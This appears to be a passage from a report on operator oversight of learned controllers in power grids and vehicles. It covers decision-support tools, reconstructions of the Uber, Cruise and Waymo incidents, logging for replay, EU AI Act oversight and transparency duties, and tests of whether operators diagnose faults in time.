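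No operator failed a task. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The last two rows deserve less weight because the researchers chose two of the three operators for their excellent results in the first round. A workload of zero also suggests that the test was much calmer than a bad day in the control room.

The tasks measured whether operators could navigate the tool, not whether they made better decisions with it. More importantly, Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that no test case included poor advice from the AI, so an operator who checked the advice carefully and one who accepted everything would get the same result. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people given richer advice agreed with the AI more often even when it was wrong. GridOptions may avoid that problem by showing alternatives, but the evaluation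 could not test this. Moderate trust may be appropriate for a tool that its users have never seen fail.

In a follow-up, *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (2026), Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos asked TenneT operators to think aloud while they worked. Operators planning a day ahead have plenty of time but uncertain forecasts, while those working in real time know what the problem is but have to act fast. So far, GridOptions supports the less urgent work, where operators have time to check its suggestions.

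Koster and colleagues propose that in an emergency the operator restrict the AI's search, for instance to one region and to under five minutes, and have it return a few options. The operator would then know which parts of the grid the AI had and had not considered. They have not yet tested this design on a real or simulated disturbance.

### AINETUS

AI4REALNET, a European research project running from 2023 to 2027, is building an assistant that includes learned agents. The project covers power grids, railways and air traffic, and its partners include RTE and TenneT. In 2026 it released its power grid software, AINETUS, as open source through LF Energy, the Linux Foundation's energy organisation. LF Energy's *AINETUS* page lists the software at the "sandbox" stage.

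The AINETUS project combines several of the ideas above. Bessa's *AINETUS*, a presentation from the project's coordinator, describes reinforcement-learning agents that propose actions, a screen on which operators can adopt them, a dashboard for explanations, and alarm functions that estimate uncertainty and predict when an agent will fail. The project also helped fund the failure predictor by Lehna and colleagues, which has the same purpose as the AINETUS alarm.

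The software currently manages congestion by switching equipment and changing generation, and voltage control is among the planned additions. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* also describes work on moving the assistant from simulation to real operation, where it would alert the operator when data limitations prevent it from running autonomously. This alert could be more useful than a prediction of collapse, because bad or missing data can be identified while the grid is still healthy, and the operator would have something specific to check.

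Bessa's presentation gives April 2026 as the planned date for combining the components on a computer at RTE. Neither the presentation nor LF Energy's page reports results from trials with operators, although AI4REALNET has written a protocol for such evaluations. The evidence for the failure alarm therefore still comes from simulated grids, in which no operator had to decide how to respond to it.

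## Reconstructing a learned system's decisions after an accident

When neither an operator nor an alarm catches a failure in time, investigators have to work out afterwards what happened. Reconstruction means establishing what a system observed, computed and did. For a learned system, an investigation has to answer several separate questions:

- What did the system perceive, and what did it do?
- Why did the model produce that output?
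- What would have prevented the accident?

With a complete recording, engineers can establish what the system detected and did by running the network again with the same inputs and weights. But a rerun does not explain the output, and it may not reveal a single mistake like the one GE's engineers found after the 2003 blackout. The explanation may lie in the training data, which the recording does not contain. Preventing another accident may not require that explanation, because a working emergency brake can stop a car whatever caused its software's mistake.

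No published accident investigation seems to concern a learned controller on a power grid, so the best evidence comes from driverless cars.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's log.

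| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately still and along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car |
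| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its classification and earlier positions. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded those positions, and it could not calculate speed or direction from the one position that remained. It therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects, none of which seemed to be crossing.

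The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared the car would react violently to false alarms. The safety driver received no warning during that second. After it ended, the software could brake hard only if this would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The safety driver had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

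NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes what Uber changed afterwards. Most of the causal chain lay in written rules and engineering decisions around the classifier.

| Part of the chain | Learned or written | Change after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable classification | Almost certainly learned | Newer software classified her correctly in a rerun |
| Discarding earlier positions | Written | The software keeps them |
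| One-second suppression of braking | Written | Removed |
| No hard braking if a crash was unavoidable | Written | Hard braking allowed, to soften the crash |
| Volvo's own emergency braking switched off | A design decision | Left on |

The written rules are also easy to evaluate. One rule limited the increase in braking to 5 m/s² per second. Even without the suppression, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the speed by only about ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or 8 mph. Uber later raised this limit to 20 m/s² per second. With the new limit and the old maximum deceleration of 7 m/s², braking for the same 1.2 seconds would have reduced the speed by about 16 mph.

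Nobody can do a similar calculation for the classifier. The NTSB says the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not account for. That explains the wrong prediction of her path better than the wrong classification, and it doesn't explain why the system classified her as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another.

Even without an explanation of the classifier, investigators could find ways the crash might have been prevented. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018, which identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. But this version included several changes, so the rerun does not show which ones mattered. Also, once the simulated car brakes, the recorded data no longer match what its sensors would have detected. Volvo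 simulated its own emergency braking, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety management contributing. To reconstruct what the software did, investigators relied on data and a playback that Uber supplied. The Volvo's standard modules stored 8 to 15 seconds of data, which let investigators independently check the car's movements but not what the software had perceived.

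### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause, and Cruise (2024) published a heavily redacted version of the firm's report in a regulatory filing.

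After a collision, the car's software inferred the point of impact from where it had last tracked nearby objects. The woman was lying so low and so close that the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg. The software located her at the side of the car and recorded a side impact. The rules required an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for this one they required the car to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position. The car set off again less than a tenth of a second after stopping. It stopped for good only when mismatched wheel speeds triggered a fault response.

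Changing classification was at the root of the failure in Tempe, but it made no difference to the dragging here, because the car's post-collision rules treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. The object's location mattered instead. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Its account suggests that the car would probably have stayed where it was if either the impact location or the map had been right. The dragging is therefore a small example of the kind of interaction Perrow described, with far too little time for anyone to intervene.

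The engineer Philip Koopman judged the car more harshly than Exponent did on the same evidence. According to Exponent, the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as the woman landed in its lane, to avoid hitting her. It sent the braking command 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it either. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) replies that physics did not rule out stopping in time. He also argues that the car should have recognized the danger when a pedestrian was stranded in the next lane and then struck there. Exponent and Koopman agree on the timeline but hold the car to different standards, so a precise reconstruction did not settle what should have prevented the crash.

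The software that predicted other road users' movements was a deep-learning model. Exponent reports that the system considered whether the pedestrian or the other car would cross its own path, but not whether they would hit each other. The published report does not address whether different training could have closed this gap.

Information about the dragging also spread slowly from person to person. Koopman notes that remote assistance staff connected while the car was still moving and seem to have known of the dragging almost at once. Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning.

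### Waymo cars and school buses

The newest investigation covers the software only in part. Waymo's driverless cars in Austin, Texas, repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one car that stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026 and sent remote assistance a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

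The record shows who supplied the wrong answer, but the NTSB's published findings do not explain why the software needed human input. The agency had not determined a probable cause when it released the findings.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a bus and then set off before its lights were off. It says that all the affected cars had already received new software to fix this. But Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was complete, and the regulator is now examining whether it was adequate. Waymo owns the cars and the software, so it was presumably best placed to replay the early cases, but that may not have been enough to prevent later ones. The January case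 suggests one reason, since changing the driving software might not correct a remote worker's mistake.

### What a replay needs

To replay a decision exactly, investigators need more than the sensor readings and the weights.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Inputs exactly as the model received them | Cleaned or compressed data can produce a different output |
| Versions of the weights, surrounding code, settings and maps | Cruise's mislabelled lane edge was in the map |
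| Internal memory and intermediate outputs | Earlier inputs can affect the decision, and intermediate outputs show where a rerun departs from the original |
| Random seeds | Some policies choose among actions partly at random |
| Timing | A late or reordered message can change the result |
| Commands from other controllers and people | The Waymo car acted on a worker's answer |

Identical inputs can still give different outputs on parallel hardware. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0 because the format cannot represent 100,000,001, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many units, and some programs add the partial sums in whatever order the units finish.

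The differences are usually tiny, but they can change the choice when a policy scores two actions almost equally. After that, the system's state and all later inputs differ too. Engineers can force a fixed order, which often slows the computation, but a different chip or software version may still give a slightly different result.

The storage needed depends mostly on how often the controller acts and whether it uses video. A grid controller that reads 1,000 four-byte measurements every five minutes would need about 1.2 megabytes a day to store its inputs. A mobile network controller that reads the same number of measurements every ten milliseconds would need about 35 gigabytes a day. Ten uncompressed two-megapixel cameras at ten frames a second produce more than two terabytes an hour. Recording intermediate outputs as well would make the record about six times as large for the policy described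 earlier, which has 100 inputs and 522 units.

For most grid controllers, then, confidentiality is probably a bigger obstacle than storage. Weights and software designs are trade secrets, and recordings can reveal customers' consumption or the faces of passers-by. In the public version of Exponent's report, even the titles of two sections of the analysis are blank. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's report in the same filing quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover those at GM, which was also the firm's client. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, on Waymo cars that hit gates and chains, the entry under "Description of the Cause" is "NR".

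A company can protect its trade secrets by having outside investigators work on its premises, as Cruise did with Exponent. Exponent's investigators spent several days examining the data frame by frame with Cruise's viewing software. Investigators who work this way depend on the company for both data and software, and Exponent states that it could not guarantee that Cruise's data were accurate or complete.

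### Flight recorders, car recorders and the ethical black box

Existing recorders were not made for replaying learned decisions.

| Recorder | What it keeps | What it shows about a learned decision |
|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder on large US airliners | At least 25 hours of readings, with 88 parameters on newer aircraft | The control inputs and the aircraft's response |
| Event data recorder in US cars | Speed, braking and similar data for 5 seconds before a crash, or 20 under a rule adopted in 2024 | The car's movements |
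| Data storage system for automated driving, under UN rules for automated lane keeping | Times of events such as activation, takeover requests and emergency manoeuvres | Whether the person or the system was driving |
| Ethical black box, a proposal | Sensor data and relevant internal states | Potentially enough for a replay, depending on what counts as relevant |

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed equipping robots and other autonomous systems with an "ethical black box", the equivalent of a flight recorder. None of the required recorders in the table would have shown the changing classifications in Tempe. Uber had a record of those classifications because it was developing the system and kept detailed logs for its own engineers.

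Unlike those logs, flight recorders follow a common standard, and government investigators can read them in their own laboratories. An ethical black box would need similar arrangements, or investigators would still depend on the manufacturer to interpret its contents.

No grid or network operator appears to have published a commitment to record learned controllers in enough detail to replay their decisions. Grid companies record faults and switching, but those recordings don't show what a controller computed. The Iberian inquiry could not get even basic fault records for some plants. Yet a controller like the voltage-control prototype in Jiangsu, which exchanged data every five minutes, would take little storage to record in full.

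Even complete logs may not settle whether an interaction caused a failure, as Sinha and colleagues found in their mobile network experiment.

### Rerunning a machine and questioning a person

A learned system's decisions can be easier to reconstruct than a person's, because engineers can rerun the system. The Cruise case supports this. Exponent timed the car's movements to hundredths of a second. To examine how Cruise had dealt with regulators, the law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. Even so, a forensic review it cites could not determine for certain which video Cruise employees had shown one regulator the day after the crash. At Three Mile Island, one operator gave two accounts of why the crew had closed the backup valve.

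Engineers can also experiment on a copy of the model. They could remove the bicycle from the Tempe sensor data and check whether the software then recognised a pedestrian. If it did so consistently in many similar scenes, they would have a partial explanation of the failure, probably more reliable than a person's explanation of their own mistake. But the test would not show how training had made the bicycle matter, and the edited data might be unlike anything in the training set.

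People can also supply facts that nobody recorded, if asked. Remote assistance workers told Cruise that they had seen and heard bumps as its car moved, but Quinn Emanuel found no sign that the company had spoken to them in the first weeks after the crash.

The comparison with people also applies only when a learned controller replaces a person. A controller that takes over a dispatcher's decisions may well leave a better record than the dispatcher did. One that replaces a relay or a control loop has no such advantage, because engineers can rerun conventional automation too, and can also read its rules.

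## Transparency and human-oversight duties in the EU AI Act and elsewhere

The law partly determines whether investigators have a record to replay and whether operators get help diagnosing a failure before it becomes an accident. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. They apply to providers, which supply AI systems or put them into service under their own name, and to deployers, the organisations that use them. A grid company that builds and uses its own controller is both a provider and a deployer.

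The EU AI Act does not cover relays and other automation that only carry out rules written by people. Its duties relevant to diagnosing failures apply only to high-risk AI systems, and many learned systems in infrastructure may not qualify as high-risk.

### When AI in infrastructure is high-risk

Point 2 of the Act's Annex III covers AI systems meant to serve as safety components in running electricity, gas, water and heating supplies, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left that list unchanged but amended the definition of a safety component. A component can qualify in either of two ways:

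- its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or to property;
- its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

The 2024 definition already had both routes but did not define "safety function". The Omnibus makes this depend on the purpose the provider sets, and excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency, automation and the like. A system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, even if its provider markets it as a way to save money.

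The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May before the amendment, are narrower. They treat a system in critical infrastructure as a safety component only if it performs one of six protective functions, such as detecting dangerous conditions or limiting damage, and directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. A system that merely causes harm when it fails does not fit any of the six. Yet *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, reports that the Commission accepts in general that a system can be a safety component because its failure would cause harm. Guidelines cannot override a regulation, so the July wording should prevail if the two conflict. Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

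The draft also limits the category to systems used by a "critical entity", a body that a member state has identified as critical under a 2022 directive on resilience. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that the same system falls outside the category when a company that is not a critical entity uses it. Owners of small solar farms are unlikely to be identified as critical, although small wind and solar plants were part of the voltage rise in Spain.

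### A voltage controller, an advisory tool and a forecaster

A closed-loop voltage controller is probably high-risk. It qualifies if its stated purpose is to keep voltages within safe limits. If the provider sells it as a way to reduce losses, it should still qualify as long as a malfunction could damage equipment or endanger people. The closest example on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page is a system that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights, which the Commission counts as high-risk.

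Under the draft, assessors should consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. A provider could cite the grid's overvoltage relays as such a backup, although in Spain those relays protected individual plants while their trips spread the collapse. The draft also focuses on physical damage and gives little weight to loss of service, but a blackout can endanger people who depend on medical equipment without damaging the grid.

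A recital of the original Act also says that safety components are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, which fits a separate alarm better than a controller that runs all day. The Commission applies this criterion inconsistently. It counts a system that detects heavy loads on bridges as a safety component, noting that managing the bridges does not require it, but excludes a traffic analysis tool partly because traffic systems can function without it.

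An advisory tool for dispatchers is harder to classify. The Commission includes a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. It excludes one that predicts outages and warns the control centre so that the operator can switch loads. The second, it reasons, is one precaution among several and does not act by itself. GridOptions, the Dutch assistant that proposes switching actions, seems closer to the excluded example. (Its reliance on optimisation instead of learning would not necessarily exempt it, because the Omnibus lists systems based on search and optimisation among the types of AI.)

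The Commission's reasoning about the excluded system has two weaknesses. First, the draft says elsewhere that human involvement does not affect whether a system falls within Annex III. Second, the Commission argues that wrongly predicting an outage does not cause one. This addresses false alarms but not missing alarms, and the alarm software in Ohio in 2003 caused harm because it stopped issuing alarms.

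If an advisory tool counted as a safety component, its provider probably could not use the Act's exemption for preparatory tasks, because the draft excludes systems that make a specific recommendation.

A demand forecaster is outside the high-risk category, and the Commission uses it as an example of a system with no direct safety function. The Commission also excludes forecasts of grid imbalance because their link to harm is indirect, though it concedes that bad forecasts could affect grid stability. A forecaster built into a voltage controller would be included, because the Commission's draft treats linked AI systems as one when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose.

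Most learned applications in mobile networks probably fall outside the high-risk category too. The Commission excludes systems that optimise a network or predict its load. AI in radio equipment could still be high-risk under the Act's separate rules for regulated products, but not, under the Omnibus, where a product needs outside assessment only because of radio spectrum or interference. The duties below would therefore seldom apply to the xApps whose conflicts are well documented.

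### Who owes what to whom

The Omnibus did not amend the articles that matter most for diagnosis.

| Article | Who owes it | Who relies on it | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, records | Provider | Deployer, authorities | The system can log events automatically throughout its life |
| 13, transparency | Provider | Deployer | Output the deployer can interpret, and instructions that state limits and known risks |
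| 14, oversight | Provider, partly through measures the deployer carries out | The people overseeing the system | Means to monitor, interpret, override and stop the system |
| 15, robustness | Provider | Deployer, the public | Suitable accuracy, and resilience to errors and faults |
| 26, use | Deployer | Provider, authorities, the people overseeing the system | Competent staff, monitoring, stored logs and warnings about risks |
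| 73, incidents | Provider | National authority | Reports of serious incidents |

Article 12 requires logs to cover events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. The Act lists specific items to record for remote biometric identification, including the input data that led to a match, but has no such list for infrastructure. A provider might therefore record a controller's actions and alarms but not its exact inputs or the version of its weights, making it impossible to replay a decision. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The final report on the Iberian blackout took 11 months, so investigators would have to secure the logs early.

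Article 13 comes closest in the Act to requiring explainable AI. The system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so a provider doesn't have to include SHAP values, a readable decision tree or any other particular form of explanation. The wording also suits a prediction or a score better than a control action. An operator who sees that a controller has switched in a capacitor can interpret that output without knowing why the controller did it.

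Article 14 comes closer to requiring that operators be able to diagnose failures. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance, and stay aware of the tendency to trust automation too much. They must also be able to override the system or stop it in a safe state. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no time limit and specifies no test in which operators must find a fault by a deadline. A controller could therefore comply and still be opaque to an operator who has two minutes to act.

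Stopping safely may also be difficult. If a controller has been holding the voltage down, switching it off could cause the overvoltage that the operator fears. A provider would have to design a fallback, such as handing control to a simple written rule, and show that it works when the grid is already stressed.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority and suspend its use. A company that suspects a fault in its controller while the grid is under stress could face the choice FirstEnergy's staff faced in 2003 over whether to restart their alarm system, but the company would have a legal duty to suspend the controller.

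Article 73 requires providers to report a serious incident once they establish a causal link between it and their system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. They must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within ten if someone has died, and within two for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Read literally, the two-day limit might not cover the Iberian blackout, because power was back within 16 hours. An incident that caused deaths or serious property damage would still fall under the ten- or 15-day limit.

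The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This helps in reconstructing the failure, because an update that replaced the weights could destroy the evidence. But if providers of Annex III systems already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, this article requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A grid company that built its own controller might be in that position.

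### No individual right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer's decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers the systems in Annex III except those for critical infrastructure, so a household that lost power because a learned controller disconnected its district could not use this right.

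The Act does not state a reason for this exception, but its other exceptions suggest some. Deployers of infrastructure systems are also exempt from assessing the effect on fundamental rights, which suggests that legislators associated infrastructure with public safety rather than decisions about individuals. A controller that sheds load acts on a feeder line, without information about the merits of each customer. Security is another likely reason. Providers register infrastructure systems nationally instead of in the EU database, and a detailed account of why a controller cut off a district could help an attacker. Answering requests from a million customers after one blackout would also be burdensome.

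The exclusion from Article 86 has little effect on operators' ability to diagnose failures. The article would give customers an explanation after the event, but operators need usable information while it is happening. Their claim to that information rests on Articles 13 and 14.

### Systems from different providers

Several provisions of the EU AI Act address interactions between systems, but none makes anyone responsible for the combined behaviour of independently supplied controllers. Article 15 comes close by requiring high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with other systems. The technical documentation must describe how the system interacts with outside hardware and software, where applicable. Article 72 requires a provider's monitoring after sale to include, "where relevant", an analysis of interaction with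 other AI systems.

In the earlier example, two voltage controllers are each stable alone but unstable together. Each provider could describe its own connection to the grid and show that its controller recovers from ordinary faults. But to predict the oscillation, it would need the other controller's gain, and the Act gives it no right to ask a competitor for that. The monitoring duty covers only interactions with other AI systems, so it doesn't expressly extend to a learned controller that destabilises a conventional one. The Act also requires risk management only for known and reasonably foreseeable risks, whereas nobody foresaw the accidents that Perrow calls normal.

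The Omnibus strengthened duties to share information within a supply chain. Under the revised Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. When another company turns an existing product into a high-risk system, the original provider generally has to tell that company about known limitations and failure modes. These duties would help a grid company that builds a vendor's model into its own controller, but they do not apply between two vendors whose products merely operate on the same grid.

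The draft's rule on linked systems has the same limit, because it covers agents that coordinate and act together for a high-risk purpose, and two controllers that affect each other by accident have no common purpose. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and it could use them to improve matters. For example, it could ask providers to list the other controllers that act on the same quantities and to report their own controller's response in a common format.

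Enforcement is also national. The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for some systems built on general-purpose AI models, but not for infrastructure systems. An interaction that crossed a border, as the Iberian oscillations did, would involve several authorities.

### The timetable

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A voltage controller that a grid company buys as separate software would normally fall under the earlier date. Incident reporting is in another chapter of the Act, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so it has no practical effect on these systems before December 2027.

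Systems already in service are largely exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully supplied one unit before that date can keep selling identical units. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. This deadline should cover traffic controllers run by road authorities, but it is less clear whether it covers a state-owned grid company's systems.

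The term "significant change" is hard to apply to learned controllers. Retraining can leave a controller's structure and purpose unchanged but raise its gain enough to destabilise a neighbouring controller. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly a change that affects compliance and that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment. A system from before the deadline never had such an assessment. A provider could therefore argue that routine retraining leaves the exemption intact, and the grid might run for years with exempt controllers whose behaviour has changed.

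The technical standards for the Act are late. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Standards on logging and oversight could settle much of what the articles leave open, such as whether a log must contain the controller's inputs.

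### The United States and South Korea

The United States has no comparable federal law on AI, but some of its grid rules are more specific than the AI Act. NERC sets mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid. Its standard TOP-010 requires control rooms to have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. FirstEnergy lacked such a monitor in 2003. Another standard, PRC-002, requires the owners of selected equipment to record disturbances with synchronised clocks and supply the data on request. Such records would have helped the Iberian panel. Both rules apply whether or not the automation is learned, but neither requires a company to record what a neural network computed.

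NERC's papers on machine learning in real-time operations are advisory. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is also advisory. It is joint guidance from American, Australian and other government agencies on AI in the computers that run physical equipment, and it recommends keeping people in the loop and designing AI so that it can fail without disrupting critical operations. A utility can follow this advice without showing that its operators could diagnose a fault. New York's audit of utilities' AI use addresses a more basic need, because a regulator has to know where such systems are running before it can set requirements for them.

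South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer to a direct duty to explain. Its "high-impact" category includes AI in energy supply and transport that may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. Companies that provide such systems must have a plan for explaining the AI's final result, the main criteria behind it and the data used in training, as far as this is technically feasible. For a neural policy, that qualification could excuse the provider from much of the duty. The explanation also concerns only one system's result, so if two companies' controllers together caused an oscillation, each company could explain its own controller accurately without explaining the oscillation to the operator.

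## Testing whether operators can diagnose failures in time

The laws described so far mostly specify what a provider must supply, such as logs, instructions and a way to stop the system. A law could instead require that operators be able to diagnose failures in time. Testers would introduce a fault or an interaction into a simulated control room and measure how often and how quickly operators identify it correctly. A controller could meet the requirement with any form of explanation, or none, as long as its operators identified the problems.

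### The time condition

An operator can prevent harm only if

t(detect) + t(diagnose) + t(decide) + t(act) < T

where T is the time from the start of the disturbance until no available action can prevent the harm.

Suppose T is 25 minutes, and detection takes 4 minutes, the decision 3 and the action 6. That leaves 12 minutes for diagnosis, including the time needed to read any explanation. An explanation that cuts diagnosis from 15 minutes to 10 would prevent the harm, but one that cuts it from 40 minutes to 20 would not, even though it saves more time.

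Average diagnosis times can mislead for the same reason. Suppose operators always need 11 minutes with one controller and always meet the deadline. With another controller, they need 2 minutes in 70 percent of cases and 25 minutes in the rest. Their average is lower, at 8.9 minutes, but they miss the deadline in 30 percent of cases. The useful measure is the share of faults that operators diagnose correctly before the deadline, which is p in the earlier formula for the expected number of catastrophes.

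The table applies the condition to three time scales. The 38 seconds come from the Iberian blackout, and the other times are illustrative.

| | Seconds | Tens of minutes | A day ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Relays tripping one after another | A shrinking voltage margin | An overload forecast for tomorrow |
| T | 38 seconds | 25 minutes | 12 hours |
| Detection, decision and action | 90 seconds | 13 minutes | 2 hours |
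| Left for diagnosis | Nothing | 12 minutes | 10 hours |

When the other three steps already take longer than T, even an instant and perfect explanation comes too late. Engineers must then lengthen T or take the operator out of the response. Limiting how fast a controller can change the system can lengthen T. If the voltage has 10 kV of margin and a controller may raise it by at most 1 kV a minute, that controller alone would take at least ten minutes to use up the margin. Two such controllers could use it up in five, so the limit has to cover them jointly. Looser coupling, such as larger reserves, also lengthens T, while automatic protection acts without the operator. But a rate limit that gives operators time to think would also slow a controller's actions to stop a cascade.

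Explanations can help most when operators have tens of minutes to act. The organisers of the 2021 grid competition chose a similar range, counting an alarm as valid only if it came 10 to 60 minutes before a failure. When working a day ahead, operators have time for almost any explanation method, even the full SHAP calculation that took State Grid Hubei's researchers more than three hours. The main danger at that timescale is that nobody will question bad advice.

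### Nuclear crews in full simulators

Nuclear regulators already judge whole control rooms by test results. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012) sets out how the agency's staff review a new or modified control room. One step is integrated system validation. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues worked out the method in *Integrated System Validation* (1997). Licensed operators run a simulator that reproduces the plant's displays, controls, delays and background noise. The testers should have had no part in the design, and the crews should not have trained on the test scenarios.

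The company seeking approval chooses measures for each scenario, such as time, accuracy, workload and how accurately the crew understands the plant's condition, and sets a pass mark for each in advance. It can base a pass mark on an engineering requirement or on performance with an existing system. The second option is close to comparing a learned controller with the automation it replaces.

The scenarios have to include failures of sensors, automation and alarm displays, and the company should not rely too heavily on "textbook" accidents. In an example from the NRC, a tube bursts in a steam generator and lets radioactive water into the clean side of the plant, where the radiation monitors have also failed. The operators lose the main sign of a burst tube, and the remaining signs, slight changes in pressure and water level, could have other causes. They can treat the symptoms by following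 procedures, but to find the cause they have to work out which combination of failures would produce those symptoms.

This practice therefore covers misleading instruments and some interacting faults. Its list of test conditions does not include an assistant that confidently recommends the wrong action. Validation also determines only if one design is acceptable, without comparing how well operators would diagnose faults with another.

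### Aviation and AI4REALNET

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes between the explanations developers and investigators need to understand a model and those pilots and air traffic controllers need to understand a result as they use it. EASA's *Concept Paper* (Issue 2, 2024) calls the second kind operational explainability and proposes assessing it on five attributes: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. Timeliness comes closest to the time condition. But an explanation could have all five and still leave a crew unable to find a fault, for instance because the fault is in another system.

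Several of EASA's objectives concern the equipment, which should indicate its confidence, monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for, and record enough data to reconstruct its inputs, outputs and exchanges with the user. The confidence indication reflects EASA's assumption that outputs may not always be reliable. These objectives cover one AI system and its user, but not two controllers that disturb each other. EASA also points out that an explanation that reveals a malfunction will not increase trust, so higher trust is a poor measure of whether explanations work.

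EASA published a proposed third issue of the paper in June 2026. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations and whether validation covers edge cases. A crew trial with injected faults would be a direct way to answer both questions.

AI4REALNET, the European project behind the AINETUS assistant, has the most detailed protocol for power grids. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on the EU research portal CORDIS covering work up to September 2025, describes a protocol with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios across grids, railways and air traffic. Programs called perturbation agents simulate failures and cyberattacks, and the project measures how well the AI withstands them and recovers. The report lists trust, usability, collaboration, workload and user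 experience as measures for the people using the AI, but not whether they diagnose failures correctly. It also mentions no scenarios in which faults interact.

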